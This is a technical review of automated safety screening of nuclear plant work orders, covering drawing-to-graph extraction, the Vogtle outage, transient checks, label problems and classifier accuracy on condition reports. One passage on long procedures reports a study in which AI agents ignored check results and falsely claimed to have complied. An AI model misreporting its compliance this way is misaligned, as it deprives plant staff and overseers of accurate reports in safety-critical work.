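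Prasad and Mahapatra (2026), in *SynthPID*, describe one way to do this. A full drawing can measure 7,000 by 4,500 pixels, and shrinking it would make the symbols too small to recognise, so the program cuts it into overlapping squares. In each square, a neural network finds the symbols, labels them by type, such as "valve" or "pump", and predicts which pairs a line connects. Where a pipe crosses the edge of a square, the program adds a temporary node so it can join the two halves later. It then merges the squares, removes duplicate symbols and produces one graph.

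They tested it on 12 drawings from OPEN100, a published nuclear reactor design. Their measure for connections, edge mAP, combines precision and recall across confidence levels. A connection counts as correct only if the program found both components and the right type of line.

| Training data | Score for connections (edge mAP) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic drawings only | 63.8% |
| Synthetic and real drawings | 72.6% |
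| Best earlier published result, with 60 real drawings | 75.46% |

These scores are probably optimistic for a new plant. Prasad and Mahapatra made the synthetic drawings by altering the same 12 drawings that they used for the test, so the model had already trained on similar layouts. When trained only on synthetic drawings, it scored 77.6% for finding tanks and 74.3% for valves, but 48.3% for a miscellaneous category. The output gives each component's type but not its tag, so a screening program can't match a valve in the graph to the one in the work order.

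Large language models that accept images can read the tags on plant drawings. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using Gemini 3.0 Pro on drawings of a nitrogen plant and a flue-gas treatment plant. In one, the model read the image and produced the whole process graph in one step. In the other, it extracted only the tags, and a separate copy of the model worked out the connections from the tags, a short description of the process and a document of general design rules. The two-step method was more accurate.

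That result offers only limited reassurance about redundancy, because the second copy was not given the drawing and inferred the connections from how engineers usually design such plants. Suppose an old modification left the cooler for pump 1B on a train A power supply. A model that relies on names and normal practice would probably connect the cooler to train B and miss the kind of exception the check most needs to find. Both test drawings also used consistent names, and the larger one had only 73 components and 101 connections.

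*Enginuity* (2026) tested leading models on diagrams from US military service manuals. The models found 61 to 87% of the components and scored between 2.6 and 3.2 out of 5 on 60 expert-written questions that required reasoning about the diagrams. Newer models may do better, but finding the symbols is easier than working out how the equipment functions. Older plant drawings create further difficulties. *Case Study* (2025), a study of gas plants, reports that manual annotations and differences in drawing style can reduce recognition accuracy.

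A fairly accurate graph can still be unreliable over a long path. If a tool gets 95% of connections right and its errors are independent, it will get all six connections on a path right only 74% of the time. An invented connection can be just as harmful here as a missing one, whereas in the coolant check the main danger is a missing connection. If the program wrongly connects pump 1B to a second power supply, it may treat the pump as having a backup and clear the breaker job.

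A plant's piping and wiring change slowly, so engineers could use this software to convert the drawings once, correct the graph and update it after each modification, instead of running the software for every work order. They could start with the safety trains and the power, cooling water and ventilation that support them. Tracing a connection would then be another exact lookup. A measure used by Zhu and colleagues would help to estimate the work involved. It counts missing and extra components, missing and extra connections, and wrong connection types, so the total is roughly the number of corrections an engineer would have to make.

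A correct graph still shows only how the plant can be connected. Whether a particular breaker is open today comes from the control room.

### The loss of power at Vogtle

On 20 March 1990, Vogtle Unit 1 lost all AC power to its safety equipment for 36 minutes. The unit was about four weeks into a refuelling outage. Staff had lowered the water level to "mid-loop", around the middle of the large pipes connected to the reactor, which left less water to absorb heat from the fuel.

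Each train had a safety bus, the switchgear that distributes power to the train's equipment. Normally, each bus could draw on a grid-connected transformer and an emergency diesel generator. According to the NRC's *Loss of Vital AC Power and the Residual Heat Removal System* (1990), one transformer and one diesel were out of service for maintenance, and the other transformer supplied both buses. Georgia Power said the jobs were an oil change on transformer 1B and a required inspection of diesel 1B.

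At about 9:20, a fuel truck in the switchyard backed into a pole that supported the power line to transformer 1A. Both buses lost power, and the pump that was cooling the reactor stopped. Diesel 1A started but shut down after 80 seconds. Operators restarted it about 18 minutes later, and it ran for 70 seconds. At 9:56 they used an emergency start, which bypassed most of the automatic shutdowns, and restored cooling. The water had warmed from 90 to 136 °F (32 to 58 °C). Georgia Power estimated that it would have begun to boil about 1 hour and 50 minutes after the loss of power.

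This was outage work, which the Idaho study excludes, but it raises the same redundancy question. The text of the two work orders would hardly have helped, because an oil change and a routine inspection are ordinary jobs and neither description would have shown that one transformer was carrying both trains.

The simple query for overlapping jobs on opposite trains would not have flagged them either, because both jobs were on train B. The planners had even kept the work on the two diesels from overlapping. Operators declared diesel 1A operable on 13 March and took diesel 1B out of service on 14 March. "Operable" was the right status to use, because the crew had returned diesel 1A to service on 12 March but it did not pass its final test until 13 March.

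The technical specifications would not necessarily have prevented the combination either. During refuelling, US plants generally needed only one source of power from the grid and one diesel, and Unit 1 had one of each. The NRC noted that plants had "considerable latitude" to remove equipment during a shutdown if they considered only the minimum requirements. The accident led the NRC to conduct a wider study. *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) traced weaknesses mainly to the false premise that "shutdown" means "safe".

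To flag the combination, a tool would have needed a graph of the power supplies along with the current state of the plant:

| Fact | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Diesel 1B and transformer 1B are out of service | Work orders and equipment status records |
| Transformer 1A feeds both safety buses | One-line diagrams and current breaker positions |
| The water is at mid-loop | Control room log or plant sensors |
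| A fuel truck is entering the switchyard | Vehicle access records |

Most of this information probably existed before the accident, but not in one place. *Documentation for NUREG-1410* (Siegel, 1992) lists six boxes of material collected for the investigation, including one-line diagrams, work orders, control room logs and a vehicle access request from the day of the accident. The Vogtle procedure *Outage Scheduling* also refers to a computer schedule database. A list of jobs and dates would have covered only the first row of the table.

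With all of the data, a program could remove each item from the graph in turn and check which pumps still had power. Without transformer 1A, pump B would have no power, and pump A would depend entirely on diesel 1A. The program would raise no alarm if its rule required one cooling path to survive any single failure, because diesel 1A should have started. It would raise an alarm if the rule forbade a single failure from cutting grid power to both trains. This stricter rule would cause more alarms during outages, so engineers would have to decide when to apply it. At mid-loop, they might have postponed the oil change until diesel 1B was back or the water level was higher.

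The truck itself would have been much harder for a screening tool to catch. It had come to refuel a welding machine, which turned out not to need fuel. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25, Supplement 1* (1991) reports that the plant did not restrict vehicles in the switchyard if they were there on official business. A tool could still have helped by listing transformer 1A and its power line as equipment to protect during the other work. After the accident, Georgia Power put up barriers and required the shift supervisor's permission for vehicles to enter.

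The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *Fission Stories #45* that the sensor responsible for the diesel's failure had failed 69 times since 1985. Georgia Power's figures show only two failures in diesel 1A's 64 valid tests before the accident. The two counts measure different things, since a sensor can malfunction without causing a failed test. The equipment status showed only that diesel 1A was operable, but searching old maintenance records for similar faults could have alerted engineers to the sensor's history. The plant's risk assessment would have been needed to determine how much extra risk that history added.

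## Checking whether work could cause a plant transient

At some pressurised water reactors, the reactor shuts down automatically if two of three sensors show that a steam generator is running low on water. To calibrate one sensor, technicians may put its channel (the sensor with its wiring and electronics) into a tripped state, which counts as one vote for a shutdown. This is safe as long as the other two channels are working properly. If a fault has already tripped one of them, the calibration adds the second vote and shuts down the reactor.

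The coolant and redundancy checks deal mainly with equipment that a job takes out of service. The transient check also covers what the crew might set off while working. In the process mapped by Al Rashdan and colleagues, operators consider whether a job, alone or combined with other scheduled work, could cause a plant transient or start an engineered safety feature. These features, such as emergency core cooling, exist to prevent a release of radioactive material or protect the public if one occurs. Starting a safety feature unnecessarily can reduce safety margins and make the plant less reliable.

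Operators check about 3,750 online work orders a year, and one in ten takes 20 minutes of research. They find that about 150 could cause a transient. For each of these, they spend another 45 minutes looking in the procedures for a safer plant lineup or another way to reduce the risk, or they move the job to an outage. This adds up to about 125 hours a year identifying the risky jobs and 112 hours addressing the risk, which together cost $47,500.

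Al Rashdan and colleagues propose three ways to automate the check. A classifier would learn from past work orders matched to transients recorded by the plant computer, which stores readings such as power, pressure and flow. A program would check the equipment against the transient labels in the master equipment list. A language model would read the operating procedures and, if the work could cause a transient, summarise the alternative ways to line up the plant.

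The equipment label would flag the sensor calibration, and a language model could find the step in the procedure that trips the channel. Neither method would show that another channel was already tripped, because that information comes from the control room. The classifier would probably clear the job, since technicians have done the same calibration many times without trouble.

Some jobs affect equipment only because it is nearby. In one operator log from the Idaho study, a breaker "tripped due to welding in the area". The welder's work order would probably have named a pipe or a bracket, not the breaker. A program could catch some of these cases by looking up sensitive equipment in the same room, if the equipment list includes locations.

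A related check identifies jobs that require the plant to reduce power first, for example to lower the risk of a trip or the radiation where the crew will work. One check in ten takes an hour, about 75 jobs a year get a "yes", and the staff cost is $75,000. The proposed automation is much the same, but uses past power reductions as the training labels. These labels should be more reliable, because operators reduce power deliberately and the plant computer records it clearly. However, plants often save up jobs for the next power reduction, so a classifier could wrongly learn that all of them needed one.

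### Why past work orders give misleading labels

To train the transient classifier, someone has to label each past job as having caused a transient or not. Very few jobs will be positive examples, because a US reactor trips less than once a year on average and maintenance causes only some of the trips. Suppose five of a plant's 37,500 online jobs over ten years caused a transient. If three of those five work orders happened to mention a relay, the classifier might treat "relay" as the main sign of danger.

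Researchers have had trouble detecting even much more common events. *A knowledge-informed large language model framework* used 10,928 reports that included 212 shutdown initiating events, just under 2%, or about 145 times the rate in the example. These were still too few for software to work out a good vocabulary, so two senior nuclear researchers wrote 44 keyword patterns by hand. On the test set, the resulting filter found 51 of 58 events and raised 127 false alarms. At the same error rates, the transient check would produce about 150 false alarms a year and one correct flag every two or three years.

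Matching jobs to transients by time creates wrong labels. If a dozen jobs are under way when the reactor trips, the program labels all twelve as dangerous, although probably only one caused the trip, if any did. A shorter time window would not solve this, because some mistakes have no effect until much later. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Processing-Enhanced Nuclear Industry Operating Experience Data Analysis*, list causes that their software extracted from 20 event reports, including relay wires connected to the wrong terminals, a wrong bolt and foreign material left behind. A wrongly connected wire may have no effect until the relay next operates, weeks after the job, and the program would then label that job as harmless.

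Prasad and Obeid Guzman (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, note that standard methods for discovering causes can't be used when there is only one observation. They used language models instead and got better results than standard algorithms on several datasets. A plant could use this approach to rank the jobs that might have caused a trip, but an investigation by engineers would label the cause much more reliably.

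The most serious problem is that operators prevent many of the transients. They identify about 150 risky jobs a year and then change the plan. If the change works, there is no transient for the computer to record. Over ten years, the labels in the example would look like this:

| What happened | Jobs | Label based on the plant computer |
|---|---|---|
| Operators saw no risk, and no transient followed | 35,995 | Harmless |
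| Operators saw a risk and changed the plan | 1,500 | Harmless |
| A transient followed | 5 | Dangerous |

A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would clear all 1,500 jobs that operators had considered risky. It would still get a perfect score if the plant tested it against the same kind of labels. The plant would discover the problem only if operators relied on the classifier and stopped taking precautions.

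Medical researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often, but only because doctors gave them more intensive care.

A better label would be whether operators changed the plan because they thought the job could cause a transient. This would give the classifier 1,500 positive examples instead of five, and it would match the question operators are trying to answer. The classifier would still copy their mistakes, including risks they usually overlook. Plants would also need to record the reason for each change, because planners move jobs for many other reasons, such as missing parts.

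### A planned switch between ventilation trains

US plant owners must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a licensee event report after certain kinds of events. Zhao, Diao and Smidts (2018), in *Preliminary Study of Automated Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Event Reports*, quote one about a planned switch between two ventilation trains on 11 January 2018. The ventilation kept the reactor building slightly below atmospheric pressure so that air would leak in rather than out. During the switch, the vacuum fell to about 0.116 inches of water, and for less than a minute the plant did not meet its technical specifications. Staff restored the vacuum by starting one division of the standby gas treatment system, a safety system that filters the building's air before releasing it. The plant found that an exhaust fan damper had failed to open fully, and repaired it. There was no radioactive release.

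The event shows how routine planned work can lead to the use of a safety system, although the reactor didn't trip and the job was a change of equipment line-up rather than a repair. The event report mentions no change in reactor power, so a labelling program that checked only for trips and power changes would have marked the job as harmless. The job's description would also have looked much like those of earlier switches that went well.

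A label for equipment that affects building pressure would have flagged the job, but it would also have flagged every switch between systems that went smoothly. A language model given the procedures might have identified that the switch could briefly disturb the pressure and suggested starting the standby system first. It could not have predicted from the procedures that the damper would stick. That would have required the damper's maintenance history, which may not have contained any warning either.

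### Using operator logs to improve the labels

The plant computer can show that power fell, but operators often write down why. Their logs could therefore help a plant label its past jobs, if software can interpret them. Al Rashdan and colleagues tried several methods on the same 100 log entries as in the word-matching test. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Shutdown | Startup | Failure | Mean |
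|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| K-means clustering | 66.6% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| CorEx topic model | 81.4% | 76.6% | 68.5% | 75.5% |
| Vicuna language model | 82.4% | 71.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Trained classifier with related words added | 87.0% | 93.1% | 80.4% | 86.8% |

K-means groups similar texts without any information about what the groups should represent. It was practically no better than the baseline, probably because log entries can be similar in many ways that have nothing to do with a shutdown. Vicuna, a small model that is now obsolete, rated each entry from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to describe the event. The researchers tried several cut-offs and reported the best results, so those results are probably somewhat better than Vicuna would achieve on new entries.

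The trained classifier in the last row came from a later experiment. For each word in an entry, the researchers added the 20 words with the most similar meanings, so the classifier had more words to use. Its mean score was more than 12 points higher than Vicuna's. In 2024, then, a simple classifier with suitable training worked better on short logs than a small general-purpose language model.

Failures were the hardest category for every method except k-means, partly because people disagree about what counts as a failure. The language model, unlike the expert, tended to treat a breaker trip as a failure, even though the breaker may be working as intended.

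Even perfect scores on these three categories would not give a plant the labels it needs, because a shutdown may be planned or unplanned and a failure may have nothing to do with maintenance. The software would also have to identify the job that caused the event, which this experiment did not test.

The researchers then tried to improve the instructions for recognising failures. Phi-3 mini, another small model, generated more than 100 prompts, and the best achieved an F1 score of 70.5%. The expert reviewed the errors and found that the model often did not consider whether the event was unexpected. The expert wrote a new prompt that defined a failure as equipment stopping unexpectedly and excluded equipment that staff had deliberately taken out of service. This raised the score to 76.3%.

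### Can language models follow long procedures?

Operators judge whether a job could cause a transient by comparing it with operating procedures, so a language model would have to apply written rules reliably. In the closest Idaho test, mentioned earlier for the coolant check, Phi-3 mini did slightly worse with the industry guideline, NEI 99-02, than with the expert's prompt alone. Al Rashdan and colleagues suggested that the rules were too complex for the generative AI of the time.

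Such a small difference is weak evidence, especially since the expert had developed the prompt by studying the model's errors on the same entries, which gave the version without the guideline an advantage.

The guideline may also define failures differently than the expert did. For example, it excludes a pump failure during a post-maintenance test if the maintenance caused it. If the expert counted these as failures, the model would have been marked wrong for following the guideline. The exclusion makes sense for reliability statistics, but it would deprive a tool meant to find harmful maintenance of some of the most useful examples.

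Phi-3 mini is also obsolete. Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *G-SHARE*, carried out a more recent nuclear test. They asked language models to classify reports of human error at Chinese plants, using a nine-step guideline that asks, for instance, whether a procedure existed and whether it was correct. An expert had classified 30 of the reports. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen-80B, along with a simple classifier:

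| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer without the guideline steps | 56.7% |
| Basic version of the guideline steps | 3.3% |
| Basic version, with a program correcting contradictions | 50.0% |
| Guideline steps with clearer rules | 83.3% |
| Simple text classifier | 76.7% |

The basic steps made the model less accurate, as the guideline had in the Idaho test. Most of the improvement came from rules for telling similar categories apart. With those rules, the model's accuracy in judging whether a procedure existed rose from 60.0% to 96.7%.

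The expert had classified 23 of the 30 reports as violations of procedure, so a tool that always answered "violation" would have scored 76.7%. The best version scored 83.3% by getting only two more reports right, and it labelled 262 of the full set of 266 reports as violations. It also missed all three cases of management deficiency, two of them because it did not identify the procedure itself as defective. A model that treats the procedure as correct could make the same mistake in a transient check.

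Results from other industries also suggest that clear instructions matter. *One Step at a Time* (2026) discusses SOP-Bench, a set of more than 2,000 tasks based on expert-written procedures in fields such as healthcare and logistics. In one setup, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. The best results ranged from 57% to 100% depending on the field. Newer models have replaced both models, so these scores may understate what is now possible. The paper's hypothesis is that vague instructions cause more trouble than complicated procedures.

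AI agents can also make mistakes when following long procedures. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents on tasks governed by procedures of 20 to 124 pages. Some agents carried out a required check and then ignored the result. Others changed the details of a rule during a long task, or reported that they had complied when they hadn't. These failures occurred across different fields and model families. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested models on manuals with tens of thousands of rules. It concludes that existing benchmarks may overestimate how well models reason, because most require only a few steps.

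The Idaho finding therefore no longer holds in general. Written rules can make a language model much more accurate, especially if they explain how to handle borderline cases. But plant staff can't assume that a model will apply a procedure correctly just because it can read the whole document.

In the calibration example, a model might find that a second channel is already tripped and still clear the job. A plant could guard against this by having the model extract the facts and an ordinary program send the job to an operator if another channel is tripped. The plant would also have to test the model on its own work orders, including jobs for which operators changed the plan, because none of these studies tested whether a model can do this check.

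### Extracting causes from event reports

Licensee event reports usually explain what caused an event, so software that can extract the explanation doesn't have to guess the cause from timing. The reports also cover the whole US industry, which helps with rare events. The NRC's database held 53,016 reports by March 2018.

Early methods relied on phrases such as "due to" and "resulted in" to identify causes and effects. Zhao and colleagues found 24 of these expressions in 70 reports and wrote grammatical rules for two of them, "caused" and "caused by". The rules covered 85% of 40 new sentences, but extracted only one word for the cause and one for the effect. In a sentence about a failed transistor, Q2, that drove a power supply to its maximum output, they extracted "Q2" and "output", so an engineer would still need to read the sentence to understand what happened.

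Zhang and colleagues went further and joined the causes into a network. In one report, the events included the loss of four steam dump valves, an open fuse, an overheated relay coil and a coil older than its manufacturer recommended. Someone had also misjudged how heavily the relay would be used. A network like this could help with the transient check, because an engineer reviewing a job on the relay might trace it to the valves even if the work order didn't mention them. The slides give no accuracy figures.

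*Causality Extraction from Nuclear Licensee Event Reports Using a Hybrid Framework* (Sohag, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy on 92 reports about motor-driven pump failures. The first step used a neural network to find passages that described a cause. Only 45 of the 4,026 test passages did, and the network found 91% of them with a precision of 77%, or about 41 correct passages, four missed ones and 12 false alarms.

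A second program used 39 phrases to separate each cause from its effect. It got 181 of 252 pairs right, or 72%. The researchers left out 27 passages in which the cause was only implied. If these count as misses, the share falls to 65%. The first step also missed some passages, so the whole system would extract roughly six in ten causes correctly.

Most of the errors in the second step involved causes inside subordinate clauses. The phrase list also appears to contain mistakes. It lists "attributed to" as a phrase that follows the cause, but in "operators attributed the trip to a loose wire", the cause comes last. That wording wouldn't match the list anyway, because "the trip" separates "attributed" from "to".

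Language models should cope better with such variations, but they make other kinds of errors. *ConstructCIE* (2026) tested language models on construction accident reports. For some models, about half of the errors came from selecting text that was in the report but was not the right evidence. A program that only checks whether a quotation appears in the report would miss these errors, so engineers would need to read the surrounding passage.

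At these accuracy levels, extracted causes are useful as suggestions. If a plant plans to replace a relay, a program could show the engineer past events in which similar work led to a trip. As with similarity search, finding no such events is not a reason to clear the job.

Event reports are also an incomplete record of risky work. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), which uses reports from Chinese plants, acknowledges reporting bias and gaps in the data. If operators postpone a calibration because they notice it would trip the reactor, there is usually no event to report. A plant that wants software to learn from those decisions has to record them when operators make them.

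## How accurately classifiers sort condition reports by safety significance

No published study seems to have tested how accurately software can screen work orders for safety. The closest is a 2021 project in which Idaho National Laboratory classified work orders for a circulating water system, but it did so for predictive maintenance, and the system has no direct safety function.

Researchers have tested classifiers on condition reports instead of work orders, to judge how serious each reported problem is. Plants hold hundreds of thousands of these reports, each with a recorded decision. The results are a rough guide to what might be possible with work orders, since staff write both in the same clipped style, and a work order that starts from a condition report usually inherits its text. However, a condition report describes a problem that has already occurred, while most work orders describe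 routine maintenance that hasn't started yet. Whether a job is acceptable often depends on what else is happening that week.

### The test on 879,485 reports

The largest test, by Al Rashdan and colleagues, used 879,485 condition reports from five utilities. Plant staff had labelled 161,941 of them (18.4%) as conditions adverse to quality, and the classifiers had to reproduce those labels from the text.

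The most accurate method combined TF-IDF with ridge regression. Ridge regression is a version of the simple weighted-sum classifier described earlier. Training finds the weights that give the smallest value of:

sum of (label − score)² + λ × sum of (weight)²

The label is 1 if staff called the report adverse and 0 if they didn't. The second term penalises large weights, which stops a word that appeared in only a few reports from having a large effect on the prediction. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

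| Method | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, ridge regression | 28,048 | 30,196 | 81.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| TF-IDF with related words added, ridge regression | 38,970 | 42,015 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| MiniLM embeddings, nearest neighbours | 48,391 | 27,695 | 80.4% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| MiniLM embeddings, CatBoost | 38,821 | 49,532 | 71.3% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
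| Falcon embeddings, ridge regression | 44,544 | 56,276 | 67.6% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| Falcon embeddings, CatBoost | 47,827 | 58,849 | 66.0% | 70.5% | 68.1% |
| MiniLM embeddings, ridge regression | 47,375 | 72,126 | 61.4% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| Falcon embeddings, nearest neighbours | 67,326 | 42,972 | 68.8% | 58.4% | 63.2% |
| Flag every report | 0 | 717,544 | 18.4% | 100% | 31.1% |

(CatBoost builds a series of small decision trees, and the nearest-neighbour method averages the labels of the most similar past reports. The percentages for the two nearest-neighbour rows come from the study's counts, which don't quite match the percentages it prints. The study also prints a precision of 0 for flagging every report, but its counts give 18.4%.)

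The best classifier missed about one adverse report in six and wrongly flagged about one in 24 of the other reports. At a unit with 6,000 condition reports a year, these error rates would mean about 190 missed adverse reports and 205 false alarms. The classifier's accuracy was 93.4%, but a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 81.6%.

A method based on counting words beat two language models. Al Rashdan and colleagues conclude that the data are largely linear, so more complex models overfit, learning quirks of the training reports that don't recur in new ones. This fits the Falcon results, where ridge regression did better than the two nonlinear methods, but not the MiniLM results, where both nonlinear methods beat ridge regression by about eight points or more. The study also gives no result for a nonlinear method with TF-IDF, so its results don't separate the effect of the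 model from the effect of the numbers fed into it.

More likely, the embeddings lost details that matter for this decision. Whether a problem is adverse to quality depends heavily on which equipment it affects. A leak from a safety injection pump probably is, but a similar leak from a car park drainage pump probably isn't. An embedding model trained on general text may place the two leaks close together, whereas TF-IDF counts each term separately. This many labelled reports are enough for ridge regression to learn useful weights for thousands of system names and local abbreviations. This could also explain why adding related words made the results worse, although it had helped with the much shorter operator logs.

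The result conflicts with *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide that the software vendor Nuclearn prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute. The guide says that logistic regression, another linear method, is usually the least accurate for this kind of task, and that deep neural networks are the most accurate if built correctly. These ratings are based on anecdotal experience, so the Idaho test is better evidence about simple models. The guide could still be right about large deep networks trained end to end on the reports, because none of the language-model methods in the Idaho test worked that way. They all passed embeddings to a separate model.

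### Rare, significant conditions

Significant conditions adverse to quality are the most important reports for a plant to catch, and they are extremely rare. Al Rashdan and colleagues' dataset of about 839,000 reports from the five utilities contained 112. At 6,000 reports per reactor per year, that is less than one a year for each reactor.

The researchers tried three methods. The first was logistic regression, trained to separate significant reports from all others. The second was ridge regression on a numerical scale, with 0 for a report that wasn't adverse, 1 for an adverse one and 100 for a significant one. The third flagged reports whose embeddings were close to those of known significant reports. To make comparison easier, the researchers set the thresholds so that each method found about 30% of the significant reports. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths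 of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, then repeating this until every report had been in the test set once.

| Method | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one utility | 2 | 4 | 56,363 |
| Similarity to known significant reports | 2 | 4 | 7,504 |
| Ridge regression on the 0–1–100 scale, one utility | 2 | 4 | 578 |
| Logistic regression, five utilities | 33 | 79 | 3,974 |
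| Ridge regression on the 0–1–100 scale, five utilities | 34 | 78 | 36 |

With only six examples from one utility, logistic regression had to flag two-thirds of all reports to find two significant ones. Data from all five utilities helped a great deal, and the numerical scale then cut false alarms from 3,974 to 36.

The scale was meant to let the model use the more common adverse reports to help identify significant ones. A significant condition is an extreme case of an adverse one, so the model can learn which words suggest trouble from the thousands of ordinary adverse reports. It then needs the 112 significant reports only to learn what an extreme case looks like.

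It's unclear how much of the improvement came from this borrowing. Ridge regression scores depend linearly on the labels, so for a given penalty the combined score is exactly:

score = 100 × S + A

S is the score from a ridge model trained to pick out only the significant reports, and A is the score from one trained to pick out only the ordinary adverse reports. The total is 100S + A, and A mostly lies between 0 and 1. If two reports both have an S of 0.02, an A of 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises the total from 2.1 to 2.9, which could determine which one the tool flags. If both have an S of 0.3, the totals are 30.1 and 30.9, and the difference in A hardly matters. The improvement over logistic regression could therefore come largely from switching to ridge regression. Testing the ridge model for significant reports alone would show whether it does.

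Even the best method missed 78 of the 112 significant reports. A plant could find more by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag many harmless reports with similar scores. In the similarity test, the scores of significant and ordinary adverse reports overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them well.

More false alarms may be worth accepting, though. If a threshold low enough to catch 101 of the 112 true cases also flagged 1% of the other reports, it would produce about 8,400 false alarms, and only one flag in 84 would be a true case. But at 6,000 reports per reactor per year, the data cover roughly 140 reactor-years, so each reactor would have about 60 false alarms a year, or just over one a week. Most plants could handle that many. The study reports results only for recall near 30%, so it doesn't show whether the method could reach this higher recall with a false-alarm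 rate of 1%.

The other classifier might still give a missed significant condition the ordinary "adverse" label. The plant would then have to correct the problem but might not investigate it as thoroughly. The study doesn't report how many of the 78 would get that label.

Exelon, which then ran the largest US nuclear fleet, got much better results with a different design. *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021) describes how Exelon's software split the text into phrases of one to three words and calculated how strongly they pointed to a real issue. It then combined these scores with answers to the report form's yes-or-no questions. On test data, a neural network alone missed 6% of real issues, and 3% of its flags were false alarms. A version that combined several measures missed only 2%, but 20% of its flags were false. For every 100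 real issues, the second version would find four more and raise about 22 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Idaho's. The slides give percentages without the number of cases, and the available data included answers from the shift review, such as whether the equipment had stopped working and why. Classification is easier with those answers, because a person has already made part of the judgement. Nobody has made that judgement about a work order before safety screening begins.

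### Labels that change between utilities and over time

A classifier learns what staff at particular plants called adverse, and plants apply that label at very different rates. In the Idaho data, 18% of reports were labeled adverse. Al Rashdan and colleagues consider 30% normal but say the share can be as low as 5% at some utilities. In their November 2021 slides, Alvey, Miller and Al Rashdan give counts for Exelon that work out to about 75%.

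The gap is even wider for serious problems. Exelon placed about 1% of its reports in the three highest severity levels ("significant" conditions in the slides). In the Idaho data, significant conditions made up about 0.013%, or one in 7,500. Exelon's equipment is unlikely to have been 75 times more prone to serious problems, so the companies must have been counting different things. An accuracy figure from one company therefore may not mean much at another.

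Tests across companies confirm this. The August slides compare models trained at two utilities:

| | Model from utility 1 | Model from utility 2 | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on utility 1's reports | 84% | 75% | Over 85% |
| Tested on utility 2's reports | 77% | 90% | Over 90% |

On the other utility's reports, the two models scored 9 and 13 points lower than the local models. The combined model did at least as well as both local models, even though it used fewer fields. A plant therefore shouldn't expect a classifier trained elsewhere to reach the advertised accuracy, but adding data from other plants to its own can help.

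Pooling can also backfire. If one utility treats a tripped breaker as adverse and another doesn't, the model receives contradictory examples. Al Rashdan and colleagues developed a way to look for such contradictions before training. It compares how similar pairs of reports are with whether they have the same label, and gives a low consistency score if similar reports often have different labels. They applied it to 4,000 reports per data set, half of them adverse, and then trained a simple classifier on each:

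| Data set | Classifier accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Utility 5 | 88.9% | 66.0 |
| Utility 3, first period | 85.9% | 65.3 |
| Utility 4 | 82.0% | 63.6 |
| Utility 3, second period | 81.9% | 63.6 |
| Utility 1 | 76.9% | 58.4 |
| Utility 2 | 71.9% | 61.0 |
| Random labels, for comparison | 51.7% | 50.3 |

Accuracy generally rises with consistency, with a correlation of about 0.84 across the six real data sets. Utility 1 is an exception, with the lowest consistency but not the lowest accuracy. Accuracy differed by 17 points between utilities 2 and 5, even though the method and the number of reports were the same. A plant could gain more from cleaning up its labels than from switching to a better model.

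However, a low consistency score doesn't prove that staff made mistakes. Two reports can have nearly identical wording and deserve different labels, for example if one leak is on a safety pump and the other is on its non-safety counterpart. In that case, the text lacks information that staff got from the equipment list. An engineer would have to read some of the conflicting pairs to find out which problem the plant has. Staff can correct bad labels, but if the text lacks information, the software also needs the equipment data.

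Utility 3's accuracy fell by four points between two periods. The study doesn't identify the cause, but it mentions that procedure changes, outages and a pandemic can all affect how staff label reports. EPRI adds that the text itself can change. For instance, staff may write shorter descriptions after a plant introduces a mobile app for reporting problems. Because of such changes, a random test set, which mixes old and new reports, may make a classifier look better than it will be in use. A fairer test trains the model on older reports and tries it on the most recent ones. EPRI also recommends this but warns that it gives only weak assurance of future performance.

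### When the human answer is wrong

All of these scores measure agreement with plant staff. If the classifier flags a report that a screener wrongly called harmless, the flag counts as a false alarm, and if it repeats the screener's mistake, its answer counts as correct.

There is little evidence on how often screeners make mistakes. EPRI says that people reach different decisions about identical reports because the criteria are unclear, the circumstances change, their training varies or someone presses the wrong key. EPRI puts the error rate at 1 to 2% for very important fields and above 25% for trend codes, which plants use to count recurring types of problem. Elsewhere, it says that people get most decisions right 95 to 99% of the time. EPRI describes these figures as anecdotal, and they come from a vendor of automation software. A proper measurement would require several screeners to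 independently label the same few hundred reports, which would cost little compared with building a classifier.

The Idaho researchers ran into the same problem when they tested software that assigned topics to reports. An expert assigned topics to more than 150 reports from a list of 119, making about 500 assignments in all. The researchers found that the expert had struggled to pick all the right topics, so they couldn't say how much the software had improved.

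With a yes-or-no label, it's possible to work out how much human error could matter. Let *d* be the share of reports on which the classifier and the staff disagree, and *e* the share that the staff got wrong. The classifier's true error rate must then lie between the difference of the two and their sum:

|d − e| ≤ true error rate ≤ d + e

In the test on 879,485 reports, the classifier disagreed with staff on 6.6%. If staff were wrong 2% of the time, the classifier's true error rate was between 4.6% and 8.6%. If staff were wrong 5% of the time, it was between 1.6% and 11.6%, so the test can't show whether the classifier was better or worse than staff.

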